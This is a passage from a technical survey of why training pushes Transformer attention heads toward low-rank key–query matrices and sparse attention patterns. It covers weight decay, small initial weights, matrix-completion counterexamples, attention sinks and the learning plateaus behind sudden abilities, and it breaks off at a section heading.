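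Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the nuclear norm of W almost equals ½(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²) throughout the heads of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that training did anything, because K and Q would be almost balanced before training. Llama 2 has embeddings with 4,096 entries and a head dimension of 128. Two random matrices of this shape, drawn from the same distribution, have nearly orthogonal columns of nearly equal length, so the two quantities differ by only about 1%. In narrow heads, weight decay therefore acts like a nuclear-norm penalty from the first step. Balance does not show whether decay is strong enough to lower the rank, since K and Q can be perfectly balanced when W has rank 128.

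### Decay that removes singular values

In the linear case one can calculate exactly how much rank the penalty removes. Take the loss

½‖S − KQᵀ‖² + (λ/2)(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²),

where S is a diagonal target with entries 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Each entry s can be treated separately. By the theorem, the best w for that entry minimises ½(s − w)² + λw over w ≥ 0, so w = s − λ if s is larger than λ, and w = 0 otherwise. If one trains a single matrix W with the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖², the best w minimises ½(s − w)² + (λ/2)w², which gives w = s/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.4 the results are as follows.

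| Target singular value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate K and Q | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Single matrix W | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 5 |

The same decay removes two directions from the product but none from the single matrix, because the two behave differently near zero. If k = q is tiny, the loss makes it grow at rate s and decay makes it shrink at rate λ, so it shrinks to zero whenever s is smaller than λ. For a single entry w near zero, the loss gradient has size s while the decay λw is almost nothing, so w always moves away from zero.

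Kobayashi and colleagues ran gradient descent on two 5×5 matrices with these target values. The singular values fell linearly as λ rose, and each reached zero once λ reached its target value. The head dimension m separately limits the rank. With m = 2, the best solution would keep only the components with targets 0.4 and 0.6.

Removing the directions with the two smallest singular values of S improves test error if they fit noise in the training data, but if they are part of the true rule, the model loses that part. In either case, weight decay also cuts the largest singular value from 1.0 to 0.6.

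This linear model corresponds to an attention head that sees one token. The softmax over a single token is always 1, so K and Q have no effect, and the trained product is the value–output matrix. The nuclear-norm theorem still applies to the key–query matrix, but there is no fixed target S from which to determine the surviving singular values.

*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies the penalty deliberately, by subtracting an amount from each singular value of a weight matrix, whereas ordinary decay multiplies each one by the same factor. Language models with 124 to 500 million parameters trained this way could be compressed to low rank more effectively than models with ordinary decay and the same validation loss. So ordinary decay leaves in place a good deal of rank that the models don't need.

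### Optimisers and architectures outside the theorem

Most Transformers train with AdamW, which is Adam with a separate decay step. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size plus a tiny constant ε. If training with AdamW comes fully to rest, each weight w and its gradient g satisfy

g / (|g| + ε) = −λw.

When λ|w| is much smaller than 1, this reduces to g ≈ −ελw, which is the condition for an ordinary penalty of strength ελ. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that AdamW can reach the same low-rank solutions. But with the standard values ε = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.1, the equivalent penalty has strength 10⁻⁹. In the linear example, it would remove only singular values below 10⁻⁹.

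Their own experiments show a much larger effect. They trained a two-layer Transformer without feed-forward layers on a recall task, in which the model reads 20 pairs of tokens, then sees one of the tokens again and must name its partner. They varied the decay only on the attention layers. Stronger decay consistently lowered the rank of both W and the value–output matrix, measured as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. It also made the imbalance between factors vanish faster, and it lowered rank in a small language model and a vision Transformer too. The equilibrium argument can't explain these results. A likely explanation is that noisy gradients keep Adam's divisor far above ε, which strengthens the effect of decay. But the divisor then differs from weight to weight, and the proof of balance requires the same λ for all of them, so the evidence that decay lowers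 rank under AdamW is experimental.

Many recent models fall outside the nuclear-norm theorem for a different reason. They use QK-Norm, which rescales every key and query to a standard length before computing the scores, so the scores no longer depend on K and Q through KQᵀ alone. Doubling K also leaves the scores unchanged. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* points out that ordinary decay acts only on the overall scale of such matrices and stops having any effect once the task gradients vanish. Rotary position encoding, which Llama 2 uses, places a rotation between K and Q, so the theorem covers the key–query matrix only in part. The value–output matrix is unaffected.

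A Bayesian analysis qualifies the result even where the theorem applies. Kobayashi and colleagues consider the cheapest pair K and Q behind a given W. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, consider all pairs. They give every entry of K and Q an independent normal distribution, which is the statistical counterpart of weight decay, and calculate how probable each product W is. The cost of a W, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability, is a sum over its singular values s of

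(m/2) × [√(1 + r²) − 1 − log((1 + √(1 + r²))/2)], with r = s/s*.

The crossover value s* is proportional to m/d, the ratio of head dimension to embedding size. Doubling a singular value far below s* quadruples its penalty, as with the Frobenius norm. Far above s*, doubling it roughly doubles the penalty, as with the nuclear norm. For example, going from r = 10 to r = 20 multiplies the penalty by 2.3.

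The two analyses differ for small singular values because far more pairs K and Q produce a W with many small singular values than one where they are exactly zero. The resulting penalty is flat at zero, so it shrinks small singular values without eliminating them. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a typical singular value of a random W is about 2√(d/m) times s*. For d = 4,096 and m = 128 this factor is about 11, well into the nuclear-norm range. Theorists who replace K and Q with a single matrix assume the Frobenius range, which is accurate only if m is much larger than d, unlike in any ordinary head. The replacement is safer for attention patterns, where it works when d and m are both much larger than the sequence length. For real heads, then, the nuclear norm accurately describes how decay affects the larger singular values but not the smallest. How far this applies to a real run depends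 on whether training behaves more like drawing a random sample of weights or like finding a minimum.

### Rank that grows from small initial weights

Low rank can also arise without any penalty. If K and Q start close to zero, so does W, and training adds directions to it one at a time, raising its rank. Weight decay instead lowers the rank by removing directions from a W that starts at full rank.

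*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves this for Transformers with diagonal attention matrices. Each entry of W is then a product kq, as in the diagonal theorem of Sheen and colleagues. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance k² − q² between the factors, but without decay it keeps its initial value throughout training. If k and q start at a small size α, this value is around α², which is negligible once they have grown. Small initial weights therefore produce balanced factors without decay, so finding balanced factors in a trained model doesn't show that decay caused the balance.

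While k and q are small, they grow exponentially at a rate g set by the pull of the loss, so they take about log(1/α)/g to reach ordinary size. Suppose two entries of W have pulls of 1 and 0.8.

| Initial size α | Time until the faster factor reaches size 1 | Slower factor at that time | Its entry in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |

As in that theorem, the entry with the stronger pull outgrows the other, and a smaller α separates them more clearly. The loss hardly changes during the long wait, then drops quickly as the larger entry settles at its best value. The time this drop takes doesn't depend on α. The entry's new value changes the pull on all the other entries, and another wait begins.

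Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small α, training consists of such stages. Each stage has a plateau of length proportional to log(1/α) and adds at most one entry. For a whole Transformer with diagonal attention matrices, this means that each stage raises the rank of W or the value–output matrix in at most one head, and by at most one. If three stages are enough to fit the data, training ends with three such directions, even if the head dimension is 128.

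The proof requires gradient flow, smooth activation functions and entries that don't become active at exactly the same time, and it covers only the attention weights. It also excludes losses with exponential tails, because the weights may then never settle at finite values. These include cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language models, which the margin predictions were made for.

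In experiments closer to practice, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained vision Transformers on image datasets and GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia text, using Adam, the usual classification loss and ordinary initial weights. W then starts with the highest rank the head dimension allows, so they measured the change W − W₀, where W₀ is the initial matrix. The rank of this change rose gradually and ended low compared with that of W₀. The trained W itself need not have low rank, and they cite a separate study that found it did not.

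The experiments use the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. This is a lenient measure, since a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has rank 101 but a stable rank of only 2. The experiments therefore show that a few directions dominate the change, which is a weaker result than the theorem's.

They also varied the size of the initial weights in a six-layer vision Transformer with a head dimension of 128. With smaller initial weights, the weight changes had lower stable rank and the step-by-step growth was easier to see. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the initial scale would not matter if training reached the same margin from every starting point.

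Weight decay gradually removes the initial weights. In AdamW, the decay step multiplies the current K by 1 − (learning rate × λ), so the initial K fades at a known rate regardless of the gradients. At a constant learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, it falls to 0.7% of its original size after 50,000 steps. A low-rank change can then become visible in W itself, even if decay has removed none of the directions that training added. W − W₀ is therefore the wrong quantity for a model trained with decay. Subtracting all of W₀ after it has faded adds a full-rank matrix back in, so only what remains of W₀ should be subtracted.

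### What the architecture favours by itself

Low rank could also arise because the best function that the architecture can represent happens to have low rank, whatever the training procedure. Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal (2026) examined this in *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* for attention without the softmax ("lightning attention"). When a matrix is approximated by one of rank at most r, the best approximation has rank exactly r, unless the original has lower rank, because every available direction reduces the error. Similarly, they prove that for sequences of several tokens and a head dimension above 1, the best fit uses the full rank that the head dimension allows, except for special targets. A W of lower rank must then come from the data or from the training dynamics.

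The exception is a head of dimension 1 with a single output number. It has one key vector k, one query vector and one value vector v, and k and v enter only through the symmetric matrix M = ½(vkᵀ + kvᵀ). M cannot have two positive eigenvalues. If the target does, the head's closest fit is often an M whose second eigenvalue is zero, so its rank falls to one because of a limit in the architecture.

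Ribot and colleagues tested whether this carries over to softmax attention. They used sequences of two tokens with two numbers each, a target with eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, and 512 random inputs. They trained a linear head and a softmax head with Adam for 500 steps from the same starting points, 30 times each, and tracked the ratio of the second singular value of M to the first. The ratio quickly fell to zero in the linear head and fell more slowly in the softmax head.

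This result is weak evidence about the rank of W, which is one by construction at head dimension 1. M combines the key with the value, so a rank of one means the two are aligned. The target also has two positive eigenvalues, so neither kind of head can reproduce the labels exactly. The result is mainly a warning about theory. Proofs about rank often drop the softmax to make the mathematics tractable, and here that made the drift to low rank look faster than it is.

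### Rank that falls while every norm grows

The margin theory and the theory of weight decay both explain low rank through a small nuclear norm. This explanation can fail for small initial weights, and the evidence comes from matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries. Training a product of two matrices to fit the known entries tends to give a low-rank completion, even if the factors are large enough to represent any matrix. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) conjectured that, with small enough steps and initial weights, gradient descent finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm. That would have helped explain generalisation, because a small nuclear norm comes with known guarantees of good performance on unseen entries.

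Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a counterexample using a 2×2 matrix. The known entries are W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and W₁₁ = x is missing. Every completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank two, but as x grows, the second singular value shrinks and the matrix approaches rank one.

| Missing entry x | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
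|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 2 | 2.24 | 10.2 | 100.02 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.41 | 1.73 | 10.1 | 100.01 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1.80 | 1.06 | 1.001 |

The effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, normalised to sum to 1. Minimising either norm gives x = 0, but minimising the effective rank sends x to infinity, so no completion does both.

Razin and Cohen prove that gradient flow on balanced factors sends x to infinity whenever the determinant of the initial W is positive and the loss goes to zero. The singular values of W change at a rate that vanishes as they approach zero, so none can pass through zero, and the determinant keeps its sign. Every completion has a negative determinant, so a W that starts with a positive determinant can get close to the known entries but never match them all exactly. As W₂₂ approaches 0 and the other two known entries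 approach 1, the determinant x·W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁ stays positive only if x exceeds roughly 1/W₂₂. Once every known entry is within 0.01 of its value, x is at least 98.

A random initial matrix has a positive determinant half the time, however small its entries are. If the known value of W₂₂ is slightly off zero, x stays finite but can still be very large. The proof that the loss reaches zero covers only the case of two factors that start from a multiple of the identity matrix. In the experiments, x grew much more clearly with three or more factors than with two, the number in an attention head's W.

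Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, found that the kind of solution training reaches depends on how the known entries are connected. Known entries are connected if one can get from any of them to any other by steps along shared rows and columns. The experiments started from tiny random weights and covered every pattern of known entries in a 3×3 matrix. When the entries were connected, as they are in Razin and Cohen's counterexample, training found a completion of the lowest possible rank, but its nuclear norm was not always the smallest. When the entries fell into separate blocks, each completely known, training found the smallest nuclear norm but not always the lowest rank. For other disconnected patterns, it generally found neither.

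They also saw rank grow in steps, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues did, and found that it depended on the scale of the initial weights. One 4×4 matrix with a missing entry has rank three only if that entry is 1.2. Large initial weights almost always led to rank four, but the fourth singular value shrank towards zero as the initial weights got smaller.

For attention, the rows of W can be treated as tokens and the columns as queries. Training sequences connect two entries when they share a token or a query. The 2×2 example in the section on margins is connected in this sense, and its solution with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank. The theorem of Sheen and colleagues for full matrices uses data where no two sequences share a query or an optimal token. This resembles separate blocks, where Bai and colleagues also find that the nuclear norm is minimised. The parallel is only suggestive,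 because matrix completion fits exact values under squared loss, while attention has to satisfy margin constraints and W grows in any case. Razin and Cohen therefore don't refute the nuclear-norm prediction for the direction of W. They do show that a preference for low rank need not be a preference for a small norm, so a guarantee that relies on a small norm doesn't follow from a preference for low rank.

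### Telling the sources apart

Each source of low rank responds differently to changes in the training set-up.

| | Weight decay on K and Q | Small initial weights | Small head dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of W over training | falls | rises from near zero | never exceeds m |
| Which matrix has low rank | W | W minus its initial value | W |
| Decay switched off | effect disappears | effect remains | effect remains |
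| Larger initial weights | effect takes longer to appear | effect weakens | no change |
| One merged W in place of K and Q, same decay | values shrink, rank stays | entries no longer grow one at a time | no limit on rank |

If the rank of W stays clearly below m with decay off and larger initial weights, the margin is a plausible explanation, provided that the data don't require a low rank anyway. Merging K and Q is a less specific test because it removes the effect of decay and of small initial weights but also changes the margin prediction from the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm. A higher rank after merging therefore fits all three explanations.

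*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) trains the same small Transformer with AdamW at λ = 0 and λ = 0.8, using a head dimension of 64 and embeddings with 400 entries. With decay, the norms of K and Q shrank in both layers, and their columns lined up in groups. If the columns of K point in only a few directions, K has low rank, and so does W. The comparison supports decay as a cause of low rank, but the paper measured the alignment of K and Q, not the rank of their product. The decay was also eight times the usual strength. It applied to every parameter, including the embeddings, so the experiment can't show how much of the alignment came from decay on K and Q.

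## Predicting when attention concentrates on a few tokens

The proposal covers sparse attention patterns as well as low-rank solutions. In the classification model behind the margin predictions, the head ended up attending to one token, but with a fixed linear readout, no other pattern could bring the loss to its lower limit.

Training has an implicit bias towards sparse attention only if spread-out patterns could fit the training data equally well and training still ends at a sparse one. If no spread-out pattern can reach the same loss, the task requires sparsity, and any training method that fits the data will produce it. Telling these cases apart requires checking whether a head with spread-out attention could match the loss after its other parameters, especially its value–output matrix, are adjusted.

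### Values and scores that reinforce each other

The clearest case of chosen sparsity comes from Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*. (Entropy measures how spread out an attention pattern is, and is zero when one token has all the attention.) They reduce a head to two sets of trainable parameters, a score aₜ and a value vector vₜ for each token t. The softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern s, and the output is the sum of all sₜvₜ. The target is a fixed unit vector β, and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−β·output)). Let uₜ = β·vₜ be the component of vₜ along β. The loss depends only on ū, the average of the uₜ weighted by attention, and falls as ū rises.

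Every attention pattern can fit this target. A head with uniform attention can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes by lengthening its value vectors. Gradient flow nevertheless changes the scores:

rate of change of uₜ = γ sₜ

rate of change of aₜ = γ sₜ (uₜ − ū)

Here γ = 1/(1 + exp(ū)) measures how strongly the loss still drives training, and it shrinks as the loss falls. The first equation means that values grow fastest for tokens that already get the most attention, and the second means that scores rise for tokens with above-average values. A token that starts slightly ahead therefore gains attention, which makes its value grow faster and gains it more attention.

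The proof compares two tokens i and j. Let A be the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. Then

rate of change of (uᵢ − uⱼ) = γ (sᵢ − sⱼ)

rate of change of (exp(−aⱼ) − exp(−aᵢ)) = (γ/A)(uᵢ − uⱼ).

When token i is ahead, both differences are positive and each makes the other grow, so neither can return to zero. If all scores start at zero and the initial values differ, the tokens keep their initial order and the gaps between their values widen. Varre and colleagues prove that the loss and the attention on every token except the leading one both go to zero.

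With two tokens, (difference in values)² − 2 cosh(difference in scores) stays constant, which makes the whole path easy to compute. If the values start at 1 and 0 and attention starts out even, the constant is −1.

| Gap between the two values | Attention on the leading token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

Most of the drop in loss happens while the second token still has a noticeable share of attention. Varre and colleagues show that this share later shrinks like 1/(log t)², which is about half a percent at t = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. Attention concentrated exponentially fast with the fixed readout that Vasudeva and colleagues studied, but letting the values grow removes most of the pressure on the scores to move apart.

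The winning token is the one with the largest initial value, which depends on the random initial weights. In this model, the bias makes attention sparse but no more likely to concentrate on a token that would be useful in a new sequence.

How much attention concentrates depends on the total pull, which is γ summed over training. Under the logistic loss, this total grows like log t, without limit. Under squared loss, the output reaches its target exponentially fast, so the total is finite and attention stops at a partly concentrated pattern. The proof for squared loss assumes that V, the matrix of value vectors, starts at zero and that the scores start unequal. Slower fitting gives more concentration, and attention became sparser in simulated regression problems that Varre and colleagues made harder to optimise.

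The concentration also depends on the softmax dividing each token's exponentiated score by the sum over all tokens. Simulations that replaced the softmax with a sigmoid or a ReLU showed no comparable effect, because these functions treat each token separately, with no term comparing a token with the average. Dividing each squared score by the sum of the squares did produce concentration under the logistic loss.

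The proofs assume that the loss pushes the output in the same direction throughout training, but attention still concentrated in simulations where that direction varied. The proofs also treat the attention scores as free parameters instead of products xᵀWz, so they imply nothing about the rank of W.

Varre and colleagues also tested trained Transformers on a task that any attention pattern can solve. They divided the vocabulary into four groups, drew each sequence from a single group and asked the model to identify the group, which any one token reveals. A softmax model with one layer and one head put most of its attention on a few tokens. When the researchers swapped the most-attended tokens of two sequences with different labels, the prediction often flipped, although all the other tokens still indicated the original label. The effect faded as they added heads and layers, because different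 heads attended to different tokens. The experiment is good evidence that training can favour sparse attention in a tiny Transformer, but poor evidence that sparsity helps, since a head with even attention would have had about nine correct tokens to outweigh the wrong one.

### An earlier account based on word frequencies

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already found attention concentrating in this way in *Scan and Snap*, which included more of the structure of text. They studied a one-layer Transformer that predicts the next token. Each sequence ends with a query token, and the tokens before it determine what comes next. Suppose that sequences ending in "the" continue with either "bone" or "mouse", that "dog" occurs only before "bone", and that "and" occurs before both. "Dog" is then a distinct token and "and" is a common one.

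If all scores start equal, the scores of distinct tokens rise. If there is only one common token, its score falls. Among the distinct tokens for the same continuation, the most frequent one gains attention relative to the others. If r is the ratio of its attention to another token's, then r² − 1 grows by a factor of exp(2 × the rise in the most frequent token's score). For tokens that make up 30% and 20% of the context, r starts at 1.5. A factor of 10 raises r to 3.7, and a factor of 100 raises it to 11.

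This growth then nearly stops. Training changes the scores because sequences with different continuations overlap in their common tokens. The changes shrink as the common tokens lose attention and the decoder, the layer that turns the head's output into a prediction, learns the correct continuations. Growth slows after about (2K ln M)/η steps, where K is the number of possible continuations, M is the vocabulary size and η is the decoder's learning rate. With K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 1, this is about 140 steps. After that, the factor grows only about as fast as log t, and in practice attention stays spread over several tokens.

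The result in *Scan and Snap* is closer to the one-token limit of Varre and colleagues than it looks. Its formulas would also reach a single token after infinite time, and in both analyses the last part of the change is logarithmically slow. In both cases, a spread-out attention pattern would also fit the data. *Scan and Snap* assumes that sequences with different continuations differ enough in their average contents for the decoder to tell them apart without any change in attention.

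*Scan and Snap* adds a reason why the chosen tokens might be useful: distinct, frequent tokens often carry the information that matters. But in a small dataset, a common word can look distinct because it happened to occur before only one continuation, and attention would then favour it too. Tian and colleagues expect larger datasets to suppress such tokens.

The analysis assumes that there are no position encodings, that sequences are infinitely long and that the decoder learns much faster than the attention. The predicted timing of the slowdown also relies on an approximation with a single common token. In a synthetic test with two continuations, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens. As predicted, raising the decoder's learning rate tenfold made training faster and the final pattern less sparse. With Adam, changing the learning rate changed which distinct tokens the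 head attended to, so the data alone did not determine the choice. In one-layer and three-layer Transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the first layer's attention became sparse and then barely changed.

Concentration need not be permanent either. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up that includes the feed-forward layers. It predicts that with nonlinear activations, attention first becomes sparse as the model learns the most salient tokens, then denser as it learns the others. With linear activations, attention only becomes sparser. Tarzanagh and colleagues likewise found that a nonlinear readout can leave attention on several tokens.

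### Attention sinks as a disputed case

In trained language models, many heads direct most of their attention to one token, often the first in the sequence, almost regardless of its content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Varre and colleagues propose that sinks result from the same feedback. In an extended version of their model, every position has its own scores, all positions share the value vectors, and every position must produce the same output. The attention of each position then ends on the same token. (The theorem doesn't explain why this should be the first token, because the proof simply numbers the tokens by their initial values.)

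They argue that a head could also produce a constant output with a spread-out attention pattern, so it does not have to concentrate on a single token. This is true in their model, where the value vectors are free parameters and stay the same for every input. In a real head, the value vectors depend on the tokens, which change from one sequence to the next, so their average is generally not constant.

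*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) uses this fact to prove that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, each sequence starts with a fixed marker and contains one trigger token among tokens with random content. The model must output the average of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

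If a softmax head at an ordinary position puts a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens, the value–output matrix must map those tokens to almost nothing for the output to be zero whatever they contain. The head then can't output their average at the trigger. Softmax attention must add up to one, so at ordinary positions it has to go to the marker, whose content never changes. Ran-Milo proves that as the largest error of a one-layer model goes to zero, the attention on the marker goes to 1 at every non-trigger position, with probability as close to 1 as desired. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position.

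A head with ReLU attention, whose scores need not add up to one, solves the task exactly with no attention on the marker at non-trigger positions. The sink therefore results from the task and the softmax together, not from the optimiser. Ran-Milo cites two heads in large language models that show the same sink behaviour. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The other, in Llama 2 7B, is active on code and attends to the first token on encyclopaedia text.

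Comparing softmax with other kinds of attention can't settle the dispute, because both explanations predict fewer sinks without softmax. Varre and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter language model with softmax attention put a much larger share of its attention on the top token than a matched model with sigmoid attention, which is consistent with both explanations.

They also trained two-layer Transformers on sequences of random tokens followed by a repeated token, where the model had to predict what had followed that token the first time. More heads became sinks when the attention function was positive and normalised to sum to one. When the loss excluded errors at the random positions, almost no heads became sinks with any type of attention. This result doesn't separate the explanations either, because a position without a loss needs no default output and supplies no gradient that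 could concentrate its attention. For heads that are active on only some inputs, Ran-Milo's proof makes demand the better-supported explanation. Sinks in general are therefore weak evidence for an implicit bias.

### Waiting for attention to find the right token

When a task demands sparsity, it matters how long training takes to find the sparse pattern. In a single pass over fresh data, this time is also a number of examples, so it bears on sample complexity. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies this time with a regression task. The input is T random tokens with d numbers each, and the target is a fixed matrix V* times the last token. The other tokens are pure noise, so any attention on them adds error, and the best pattern puts all its mass on the last token.

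Their simplified head has one trainable score per position and a value–output matrix V. V starts at zero, and attention starts uniform over the T tokens. The loss hardly moves for a long time and then drops sharply. It plateaus at first because the scores get no gradient while V is zero, and V learns slowly while the relevant token gets only 1/T of the attention.

Let w be the size of V in the direction of V*, and let g be the lead of the relevant token's score over the others. Near the start, gradient flow gives

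w = sinh(λt) and g = cosh(λt) − 1, with λ = 1/(T√d).

At λt = 0.1, w is 0.1 and g is only 0.005, so the model learns the values first. As w grows, it gives the scores a clearer signal, and the extra attention then speeds up the learning of V. The model of Varre and colleagues has the same kind of feedback, but here the data determine which token attention concentrates on. The plateau's length is proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

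Zucchet and colleagues fitted power laws to the length of the plateau in three settings. In the recall task, the model reads pairs of tokens, then sees the first token of one pair again and must name its partner. For this task, the number of pairs replaces T and the vocabulary size replaces d. The table gives the factor by which doubling each quantity lengthens the plateau.

| Setting | Doubling the sequence length | Doubling the dimension or vocabulary |
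|---|---|---|
| Simplified head | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Two-layer Transformer with Adam, same regression task | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Four-layer Transformer, recall task | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The sharp drop appears in all three settings, but the simplified theory does not give the right exponents for the Transformers. Some of the difference comes from the optimiser. In a one-layer Transformer, plain stochastic gradient descent took up to nearly 100 times as long as Adam. Some comes from the task, because finding the relevant token by its position is easier than recognising a marker. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the recall task depends so strongly on length because two layers must learn sparse patterns together, one to link the members of each pair and the other to find the right pair.

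Repetition in the data shortens the wait. If the relevant token occurs B times in the sequence, it starts with B times as much attention, and the plateau shrinks by a factor of B. The target pattern is then also less sparse. The other kind of repetition is across sequences, where the relevant token is a particular fixed token with probability p. The plateau is then proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

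For d = 64, p = 0.5 cuts it to about a quarter, while p = 0.1 cuts it by only 17%. The head learns the repeated token's part of V* quickly, which draws attention to the right position, and the rest of V* follows. The gain appears on test sequences without repetition, but it is temporary, because the head learns the unrepeated directions more slowly in the long run.

In the recall task, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast, again tested without repetition. Too much repetition led to rules that did not generalise. For example, if the queried token appears several times, the model can answer with its most frequent partner, which fails when every pair occurs once. Zucchet and colleagues state that their theory covers the speed of learning and not generalisation. They also note that the recall task, unlike the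 regression target, does not hard-code a sparse pattern. But each answer depends on one pair, and attention to the others mixes in wrong answers, so the sparse patterns in this task are only weak evidence that training favours sparse solutions.

### Sudden abilities in language models

The same waiting time may explain why language models acquire some abilities abruptly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random initialisations of each. For short tasks, such as completing a repeated string of numbers, they looked for the checkpoint at which the right token first became the model's top prediction. The probability of the right token typically stayed low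 and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied with the initialisation, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

To test whether attention was responsible, they inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it. This change alone recovered most of the improvement. It is stronger evidence than timing alone, because the rest of the earlier model evidently needed little further change. But they selected the heads by how much each one raised the same probability, which favours a large effect. They also discarded heads that had shifted attention to the first token for every query, since many of the heads with the largest effects looked like attention sinks. The tasks were simple, and most of the analysis used a single prompt per task.

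Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on two synthetic tasks where the correct pattern is known. In the linear map task, the model reads S random bits and must output S new ones. Each new bit is the parity of s particular input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. With S = 16 and s = 3, the loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. In the drop they examined, two heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct input bits.

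For larger S, patterns of intermediate sparsity were the hardest to learn. At S = 8 the model learnt every value of s, but at S = 16 it had the most trouble when s was about half of S. At S = 32 it failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps in almost every case except s = 1 and s = 32. One likely reason is the number of candidate patterns. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and one way to choose all of them. Attention also starts out nearly uniform, which is already the right pattern for s = S. So training does not push every head towards a few tokens, and the model can learn a dense pattern when a task needs all of them.

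The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The required pattern is the same for any row length, but longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bonus to the scores of the correct tokens, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps for every row length. With a similar bonus, the linear map model learned the case S = 16, s = 8 in under 1,000 steps, after making almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. Finding the pattern was therefore harder for the models than computing the answer from it.

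More heads helped on both tasks, possibly because each head searches for a pattern separately. Zucchet and colleagues found that adding heads slightly lengthened the plateau in their regression task, though they did not retune the learning rate for each size. Baherwani and colleagues also kept the total width at 128 and divided it among different numbers of heads. A model with 128 heads of dimension 1 still solved the linear map task. W has rank at most one in such heads, so training can find the patterns this task demands even when the architecture imposes the lowest possible rank. On the cellular automata, the model with 128 heads learnt much more slowly than models with fewer, wider heads, probably because each head needs room to store information about which rule applies.

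## Measuring the rank of weights and the sparsity of attention

Heads of dimension 1 can learn sparse attention patterns, and heads with a full-rank W can attend to a single token, so one has to measure rank and sparsity separately. Each measurement requires choosing an object to look at, a number to compute from it, and a baseline to compare that number with. Papers on rank make these choices differently, so the same model can look low-rank in one and full-rank in another.

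### Choosing the object

The predictions about margins concern W, the key–query matrix of a single head. The weight-decay theorem also covers the value–output matrix. The account based on small initial weights concerns the change in W since initialisation, which is W minus what remains of the initial matrix after weight decay.

Published measurements often cover larger matrices than the W of a single head. Software usually stores the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, whose singular values are easy to compute. In Llama 2 7B that matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, while the W of each head has rank at most 128. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) adds up the effective ranks of four matrices per Transformer block, one of which holds the queries, keys and values of every head. Such a total may help in comparing optimisers, but a low total does not establish that any W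 has low rank.

Measuring the singular values of K and Q separately does not determine how close W is to low rank. Take a head of dimension 2, and write diag(4, 1) for the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. If K and Q are both diag(4, 1), then W is diag(16, 1), which is close to rank one. If Q is diag(1, 4) instead, its singular values are the same, but W is diag(4, 4), which weights both directions equally.

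This problem arises in practice with rotary position encoding, which rotates keys relative to queries by angles that depend on the distance between the two tokens. With K = Q = diag(4, 1), the singular values are 16 and 1 without rotation, but 4 and 4 after a rotation of 90 degrees. The same head is therefore nearly rank one at some distances and clearly rank two at others. K Qᵀ omits the rotation, so it describes only a token attending to itself.

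Measuring sparsity requires the attention pattern on real inputs. This pattern is a matrix with one row for each attending token, so it has its own rank. If every token attends only to itself, the pattern is perfectly sparse and has full rank, but if every token attends only to the first one, it is equally sparse and has rank one. "Low-rank attention" can therefore refer to W or to the pattern, and the two ranks can differ widely.

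### Choosing a measure of rank

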